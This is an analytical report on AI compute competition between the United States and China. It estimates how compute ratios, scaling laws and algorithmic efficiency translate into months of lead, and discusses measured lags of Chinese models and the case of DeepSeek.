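China would first have to take the chips from companies that want to keep them. Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance compete with one another in cloud computing or AI, and each has its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so those customers matter less to Chinese AI companies than to American ones. But lower revenue also means that the government would have to cover more of the cost of new chips. Smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's compute, would be especially hard to collect because their owners have good reason to hide them.

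Beijing wants to unify the country's computing, but its published plans are not for a single AI project. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centers that would run mostly on Chinese chips. State media present the grid as a service for everyone. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), officials and engineers compare using it to flipping a light switch and call it a decades-long project. A "core node" that opened in July offers outside users more than 100,000 AI processor cards, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026).

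These plans could still make pooling easier later. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports the industry ministry's announcement that it can now monitor computing power across the country. Knowing where the chips are and being able to send work to them is part of what pooling requires. But that is still some way from the scenario, in which China starts moving its chips into one AI effort in 2026.

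Different kinds of chips are also hard to use together. Each kind needs its own software, and in a training run that combines them, fast chips may have to wait for slow ones. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the software for assigning jobs among them took years of heavy investment. That software sends different jobs to different chips, which is easier than splitting one job across them. A Chinese project would have to manage mixed chips with less reliable tools. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

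### Training across several sites

Much of this would matter less if a project could use distant data centers as a single cluster. In ordinary training, groups of chips process different batches of data and calculate changes to the model's parameters. They must combine their results before each new step, so slow links leave chips idle. Dean thought that in 2024 OpenAI's rented data centers were probably not linked well enough for a training run larger than its biggest cluster, about 100,000 H100s, could handle.

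Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site take many steps before it exchanges results, or by letting sites continue without waiting for the others. Harithas writes that China is reportedly already training models in distributed data centers, but he thinks this approach still needs breakthroughs in methods that don't require all chips to stay synchronized. American companies are working on the problem too. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects clusters of around a million chips by 2030, probably spread across several data centers. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, describes training across campuses as a growing focus and lists Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus among the largest.

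If training across several sites works well, the 18-fold gap between the largest American and Chinese sites matters much less, and each developer's or country's total compute matters more. Horinger, Wuhu, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei and a new one at Ulanqab together have about 250,000 H100e, three times as much as Horinger alone. That is still a sixth of Colossus 2, and American developers could link their much larger sites in the same way.

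Much AI work doesn't need one huge site. Experiments and the generation of training data with an existing model can mostly be run in small, separate jobs. In Dean's forecast, training runs use 40% of a leading company's compute in 2025 but only 20% by late 2027, when research experiments use 35%. A project with many medium-sized sites could do most of this work with little loss. The size of the largest site matters most for a developer that wants to train one very large model quickly.

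### Whether the United States could pool too

American developers already rent compute from several owners. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older xAI data center with about 300,000 H100e, so a single contract gave it nearly four times the capacity of Horinger. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, including up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell compute to Anthropic, also compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own needs first.

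Renting may concentrate compute much further. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue without a large economic change, because the rest of the industry would soon have few chips left to give up.

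A government could go further and merge the leading projects. The five American developers had about 38% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, nearly six times as much as a Chinese project with 6.7%. If both countries pooled the same fraction of their chips, the ratio between their projects would return to the national ratio of about 7. The national total is therefore a better guide to a long contest in which both governments intervene than to one that ends before the United States responds. An American merger would also face rival owners, incompatible chips and paying customers, who bring in far more money than China's do. China could gain from pooling mainly while the United States is still deciding whether to follow.

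## Turning a compute ratio into a capability gap and a time lead

At the end of 2025, the United States had about eight times as much AI compute as China, and OpenAI had perhaps 2.5 to 6 times as much as the largest Chinese developer. How much such ratios matter depends on how much better they should make the leader's models and how many months the follower needs to match those models.

### Why ten times the compute doesn't make a model ten times better

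Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes with the compute and data used to train it. Researchers found them by training many models of different sizes and measuring each one's error, for example how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same percentage. If that percentage is 10%, a developer with ten times its rival's compute gets an error 90% as large as the rival's, and one with a hundred times the compute gets an error 81% as large. Developers can predict these gains before they pay for them, but each further cut of the same percentage requires ten times as much compute as the last.

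Test scores follow an S-shaped curve, because they can't rise above 100%. Researchers therefore often use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that ten times the training compute raises a model's log-odds by 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 50% would rise to 69%, and a second tenfold increase would take it to 83%. A model already at 90% would gain only five points, but that would halve its errors, which can matter a great deal in long tasks where every step has to succeed.

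The 0.79 is an average over models of all sizes. For the larger half of the major developers' models, the same regression gives only 0.47, enough to lift a score from 50% to 61%. Returns to compute may be falling faster among the largest models than the simple law implies. But the compute figures for those models are the least reliable, and errors in them make the effect of compute look smaller than it is.

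### How much frontier progress came from compute

The study by Mertens and colleagues is the most direct attempt to separate compute from everything else that makes models better. It covers 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models (models anyone can download) from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and the team added proprietary models from other sources. They calculated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of word fragments in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

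log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Models are grouped into three periods of nine to twelve months, and the period effect is the same for every model in a period, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect captures what a company does better than small developers with equal compute. This "secret sauce" of the title includes private data, good engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

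Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it. The table breaks down two changes over the study period, in log-odds. The first is the rise in the best score in the data, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the change in the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, low score.

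| Source of the change | Best score (30% to 85%) | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first column, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than the whole gain because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. In the second column, better methods let developers reach the same score with a fiftieth of the compute. Followers can therefore reproduce old capabilities with much less compute, while new ones have mostly come from larger training runs.

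The first column needs some caution because its figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside guess. That guess is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released later. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would drop from 2.9 to 2.1 but would still be by far the largest. The starting point, Llama 2 70B, is also odd, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Epoch AI estimates that it used 26 times the training compute the study gives for Llama 2 70B. Starting from GPT-4 would shrink both the growth in compute and the gain in scores. When Mertens and colleagues excluded the outside guesses, DeepSeek V3 became the top model, and compute contributed 1.5 against 0.7 for shared progress. The ranking stays the same, though the exact percentages would probably change.

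The 80–90% figure also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data didn't include the compute these models use after training. Adding ten of them lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though compute remained the main driver. Reasoning models now lead the field, so the figure describes a period that has largely passed.

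Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the study period. Differences between developers were larger, with some up to 61 times as efficient as others. The extreme values belong to companies such as Microsoft that did well with small models, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. The regression estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but it is so uncertain that OpenAI may have had no advantage. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

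Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. Their data supports this for a follower whose compute stops growing while the leader's rises a thousandfold. A steady tenfold ratio gives a much smaller advantage, which they estimate at 0.79 log-odds, about a third of the rise in the best score during the study.

### From a ratio to a number of months

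Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years the follower has gᵗ times what it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = R, and taking logarithms gives

time lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

With R = 10 and g = 12, for example, the lead is 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

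| Ratio R | g = 4 | g = 12 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 40 months | 22 months | 12 months |

The lead grows slowly with the ratio. To double an 11-month lead, the leader needs a hundredfold advantage, not a twentyfold one.

The growth factor g is the product of growth in chips and growth in algorithmic efficiency. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The 7.5-fold shared gain that Mertens and colleagues found took roughly 20 months, or about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a g of about 12. This estimate is rough because training runs may not grow at the same rate as the total stock, and because in the regression the whole 7.5-fold gain comes before mid-2024. A g of 4 would mean that followers get more chips but hardly improve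 their methods. The rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would imply a g of about 100, but that is probably too high because the endpoints are doubtful.

Along each row of the table, progress speeds up and the lead in months shrinks, but the leader keeps the same multiple of the follower's effective compute. Its models also stay just as far ahead on any test where performance depends on the logarithm of effective compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a speed-up of this kind, with frontier progress accelerating by 90% in April 2024. If g was 4 before that, it would have been about 14 afterwards, and the lead from a tenfold compute ratio would have shrunk from 20 months to between 10 and 11.

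### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that both sides use the same algorithms. AI Futures Project defends this by arguing that secrets leak, since developers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it. If the leader has private methods that triple its efficiency, a tenfold ratio in chips becomes a 30-fold ratio in effective compute, and at g = 12 the lead grows from 11 months to 16. If the follower has the threefold advantage instead, the lead falls to 6 months. The spread between developers in the "Secret Sauce" study makes factors of this size plausible in either direction.

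It also assumes steady growth. Testers usually measure lag as the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has today. A time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides grow at the same constant rate. Suppose a leader with a tenfold advantage has been growing 12-fold a year, but the follower now grows only sixfold a year. The follower is 11 months behind by the testers' measure, but it will need 15 months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader will have pulled further ahead.

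Finally, the formula assumes that both sides use their compute in the same way. If the leader uses half of its compute to serve customers and the follower uses a fifth, a tenfold advantage in chips shrinks to about sixfold for research and training, and the lead drops to 9 months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index and data through December 2025, it found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

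Newer estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the model's chance of completing the task depends on the difference between the two. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 came out in June and was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

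An eight-month lag can correspond to a large difference in ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. But on three math contests, the two models scored within three points of each other.

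The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old, while CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but its estimate is the better one because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were not public, so developers had less chance to train for them.

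The same dispute broke out in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 counted 12 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks on which K3 outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, put the remaining gap at perhaps three to five months.

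Government testers found a wider gap in hacking. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had models attack a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models got past step 28. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. The testers did not give an overall lag in months.

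K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5 scored 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi noted that a preliminary version of K3's score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which suggests steady progress.

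| Measurement | Lag | Effective compute ratio this implies if g = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | 7 months | 4.3 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 5.2 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| Index scores reported by SCSP, Kimi K3 | 4 months | 2.4 |

An estimate of one model's lag can easily be off by a few months, because the frontier moves in jumps. For open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight index points in early 2026. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be a lag of about seven months rather than the four measured.

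The lag seems to have shortened. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Over the same period the gap in chips probably widened. Faster progress would explain how both could happen, because it shortens a lead in months even when the compute ratio stays the same.

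### Why the lag is shorter than the national ratio implies

At g = 12, a national compute ratio of 7 (counting by location) to 14 (counting by ownership) implies a lag of 9 to 13 months, about twice the measured lags. The ratio between the largest developers, 2.5 to 6, implies 4 to 9 months, which fits the measurements well. But the fit is partly luck, because the Chinese figure in that ratio is a guess and g = 4 would imply 8 to 16 months.

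Smaller Chinese companies are a harder test of this conversion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A ratio above 10 should put Z.ai at least 11 months behind, yet CAISI estimated that its GLM-5.2 was six months behind. Something other than Z.ai's own compute must have had the same effect as multiplying that compute by about three or more.

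Comparisons of individual models leave a similar factor unexplained. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 16 times the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which at g = 12 implies a lag of 13 months. But K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about as well as the best American models of April 2025, a lag of roughly seven months. The estimated compute ratio is nearly four times what a seven-month lag implies. The relationship looks even looser for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 120 times as much training compute as K2 Thinking but scored only two points higher on the index. The compute estimates for both American models are speculative, but the error in Grok 4's would have to be enormous for the formula to hold.

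Chinese companies may get part of the missing factor from each other. Chinese AI workers told the newsletter writer aiproem that DeepSeek openly releases a strong base model and other companies close the remaining distance with further training (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*). DeepSeek's compute should then be counted along with those companies' own. This explains less about Z.ai, which has released its own series of models since 2021. Chinese developers also learn from American models through published methods and distillation.

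Public comparisons may also understate the American lead. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies hold back many of their models. If the leading company uses its best model internally for three months before release, a public lag of six months means a real lag of nine. But Chinese companies can do the same, and Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

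The last possibility is that g is well above 12. The national ratio of 8 would produce a seven-month lag if effective compute grew 35-fold a year. This is plausible because the estimate of 12 relies on data that doesn't include reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced more than twice as fast with reasoning models as without them. If 12 describes the slower pace, the faster one corresponds to a g above 300, and even the national ratio would then produce a lag of only about four months. The observed lag fits a small ratio with moderate growth about as well as a large ratio with very fast growth, so the lag alone can't establish how much compute matters.

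### Two forecasts of the lead

AI Futures Project forecasts that China will trail by three to six months through 2028. It assumes that national shares of compute stay at their 2024 levels through 2027 and that American enforcement remains poor. It also assumes that China's chips are pooled, which leaves the leading American project with only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of its Chinese rival. At g = 12, that ratio would give a lead of two to three months. A g of about 4 would give 3.5 to 6 months, which fits the forecast much better. AI Futures Project says that relaxing its assumptions about enforcement or pooling would widen the American lead in compute.

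If both sides also got the 25-fold speed-up modeled by AI Futures Project, starting from a g of 12, a twofold compute ratio would give a lead of about four days. So if the lag stays at three to six months during such a period, it must depend on something besides the compute ratio. The most likely cause is that China is later than the United States to get the AI systems that do the research. In the scenario, China tries to steal American algorithms and finished models but never fully catches up.

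In May 2026, Anthropic described a much longer possible lead. It wrote that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they tighten chip controls and stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centers, and distillation. Anthropic cites an outside estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but it shows no calculation linking that ratio to a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would make its own models harder to copy.

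With R = 11 and g = 12, the formula gives a lead of just under 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would need a ratio of 144, or a follower whose effective compute grows only 3.3-fold a year. The world's chip stock alone has been growing about that fast, so a Chinese developer that kept pace in chips would have to gain nothing from better methods. Anthropic argues that compute also produces better algorithms. If the leader kept those algorithms private and they tripled its efficiency, the lead would be 17 months. A 24-month lead would require a 13-fold efficiency gain.

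Anthropic also expects AI systems to speed up AI research. If Chinese developers sped up too, the lead in months would shrink, so Anthropic's forecast requires that they mostly don't. The forecast therefore depends heavily on where their progress comes from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of it to capabilities extracted from American models, but analysts cited by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, say that this is not the only explanation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what China could do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. If Chinese developers could manage only fourfold growth on their own, an 11-fold ratio would give a lead of 21 months once the United States cut off the rest. If they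 could sustain 12-fold growth on their own, stopping distillation would add little, and the lead would stay at about a year.

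## Whether efficiency gains shrink a compute leader's advantage

Every gain in algorithmic efficiency helps a follower with few chips, because a capability that only the leader had enough compute to reach last year takes much less compute this year. On this view, a compute lead gives only a temporary advantage, since a developer with a modest budget can soon train a model that matches each new ability the leader reaches first.

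In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. If training costs fell at the same rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could build the leader's current model in about 11 months without buying more chips.

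But these are costs of running models, and training costs have probably fallen more slowly. Part of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware and part from competition. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in running costs takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A follower short of chips can't easily supply that extra compute.

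*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running costs fall more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. Estimates for training vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute needed for a given performance falls two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The highest estimates include everything that reduces the compute needed to reproduce an old capability, including training on a stronger model's outputs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would need 25 months to reach the leader's present level if efficiency improved threefold a year, and seven months if it improved 60-fold.

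Even the slow end of that range is enough to spread capabilities widely. Epoch AI reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The erosion argument is therefore right that capabilities spread, but falling costs alone don't show that the leader's advantage shrinks.

### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what falling costs do to leaders and followers. It has two steps. Money buys compute, at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and compute buys performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms:

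performance = algorithms(hardware(investment))

Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy falls about 3.6-fold a year. The cost of training one standard image classifier fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year.

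In this model, an efficiency gain has two effects. More developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less (the access effect). Each developer, including the leader, also gets better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, both improve their efficiency tenfold, and neither buys more chips. In the "Secret Sauce" study, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2 on average. The table includes scores based on that effect for a test where the follower starts at 50%.

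| Efficiency gain so far | Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Follower's score | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 50% | 69% |
| 10-fold | 10 | 100 | 69% | 83% |
| 100-fold | 100 | 1,000 | 83% | 91% |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 96% |

After the first tenfold gain in efficiency, the follower reaches the leader's old score of 69%, but the leader now scores 83% and still has ten times as much compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors keep discovering new capabilities first, even as old ones spread to smaller companies and eventually to individuals.

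This result depends on three assumptions: that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. None of these holds in practice, and the departures from them help the compute leader in some cases and its competitors in others.

The assumption of constant spending is the easiest to drop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Suppose the leader's training compute grows at that rate, the follower's stays constant, and efficiency triples each year for both. The leader's compute advantage then grows from 10 times to 50 times in the first year, but the follower still reaches the leader's original level after 25 months. A follower can therefore eventually match each of the leader's past models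 while falling further behind the newest one.

### When the leader's advantage does shrink

The gap between the scores in the table shrinks from 19 percentage points to about 5, even though the compute ratio never changes, because no score can exceed 100%. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times more compute could improve on it by less than one percentage point.

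In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that even language model companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage, because each further increase in compute reduces a model's error by less. The gap also shrinks if the leader always has ten times the follower's compute. If a tenfold increase in compute cuts avoidable error by a fifth, the leader's avoidable error is 0.8 when the follower's is 1. After both increase their effective compute a thousandfold, the errors are 0.41 and 0.51, so the gap has roughly halved.

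How much this helps a follower depends on the consequences of errors. In the last row of the table, the leader answers 96% of questions correctly and the follower 91%. On a job with 20 steps that must all succeed, and where mistakes are independent, the leader's model finishes 44% of the time and the follower's 15%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a related distinction between bounded measures, such as benchmark accuracy, on which followers catch up no matter how fast scores rise, and measures with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Developers keep giving models longer and harder work, so a ceiling on any one test is little evidence of a ceiling on usefulness.

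Some uses have a threshold beyond which extra capability adds little. A voice-controlled appliance, for example, needs to recognize only a fixed set of commands. The same can be true of dangerous uses, and Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not find cures for toxins that someone designed with a weaker one. In such fields, the leader's advantage is the time before others cross the threshold, and staying ahead afterwards may not help much. In fields where the parties compete directly, such as stock trading, even a very small advantage can matter a great deal. Cybersecurity probably has elements of both, since a weak attacker can exploit an old flaw but a stronger defender may find that flaw first.

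Unequal gains can also change the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's. If a new method triples efficiency in small training runs but stops working in large ones, the follower gains threefold, the leader gains nothing, and a tenfold ratio falls to about 3.3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers who face a long-term shortage of compute might look for such methods, as university researchers already do to some extent. A leader's advantage could also shrink if it has already used most of the good training data, because it would have less left to train on with its additional chips.

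A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up the difference with methods ten times as efficient as the leader's, for as long as it kept them secret. With efficiency improving threefold a year, those methods would have to be about two years ahead. So far secrecy has mostly helped the leaders. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, while Chinese companies have released many of their best models for anyone to inspect. Mertens and colleagues found enough efficiency gains from proprietary methods to conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

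### Gains that grow with scale

The Pilz model treats an efficiency gain as helping everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether progress has worked that way. They started from an earlier estimate that the training efficiency of language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

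Gundlach and colleagues measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained the new way with a tenth of C, the gain at C is 10. Researchers usually treat this gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C, so an invention could have a gain of 10 in a small training run and 300 in a large one.

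Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see how much it contributed. They took a small Transformer (the network design behind current language models), replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured the extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the leading design before Transformers, they gave a gain of only 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

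They then trained LSTMs and Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and found that the gap between the designs widened with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, adds a factor of 3.7 and also matters more in large runs. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6.

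Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, algorithms improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips expected under Moore's law over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones.

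A university group with a few chips therefore gained much less from the past decade than the headline figure suggests. A national rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is in a much better position, since it trains large models too. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponent for Transformers implies that ten times the compute cuts avoidable error by about 19%. The widening gap between the two designs implies a figure of about 14% for LSTMs. So when a leader and a follower with a tenth of its compute both switched to Transformers, the leader's avoidable error went from about 14% below the follower's to about 19% below. This favors the leader, but far less than a comparison between 3,360 and 20 would suggest.

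*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. Suppose a developer's capability is its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality above the level of its compute adds nothing. With algorithms of quality 10, a follower with 10 units of compute reaches 100 and a leader with 100 units reaches 1,000. If quality rises to 100 for both, the follower stays at 100 and the leader reaches 10,000. Even freely published methods would then widen the gap. Actual progress seems to lie between this case and the Pilz model.

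The experiments have serious limits as evidence about today's developers. The fitted curves begin at 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 figure is for about a million times as many operations, so a small error in the slope changes the result a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way, the share of the two main changes stayed above half, but the exact multipliers were less stable. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team did not test training data, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

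The next efficiency gains may not depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the older design used as the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each word, improve by about 63% a year if the models keep growing. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they have a constant twofold advantage. Most of the past gain came from one design change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and these data don't show when another will come or whether it will favor large developers as much.

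### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known counterexample to the claim that compute decides who leads. The Chinese company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which had come out only months before.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training time of 2.8 million chip-hours and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, as Pilz and colleagues note. As DeepSeek stated, the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not other costs such as earlier research and experiments. If the final run took a tenth to a quarter of DeepSeek's research compute, as it did at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the computing time for the whole effort would have cost $22 million to $56 million.

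SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed that estimate, but even if it is right, it doesn't contradict the $5.6 million figure for V3, because the servers last for years and are used for many other jobs. The $5.6 million is a fair measure of what it costs to repeat V3 once somebody knows how, while the cost of having a company that can invent it is closer to $1.6 billion.

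V3 also departed less from the trend than the reaction to it suggested. Its size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If efficiency improved threefold a year, matching GPT-4 after 21 months would take about a seventh of the compute. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of a threefold trend, but probably by a small factor. DeepSeek was a very good follower benefiting from the access effect.

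DeepSeek's V3 is a poor test of what export controls can do, because the controls had left the company with nearly everything it needed for a training run of that size. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800s, which Washington did not ban from sale to China until October 2023. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for V3. Their main weakness was slow links between chips, which DeepSeek worked around with careful engineering.

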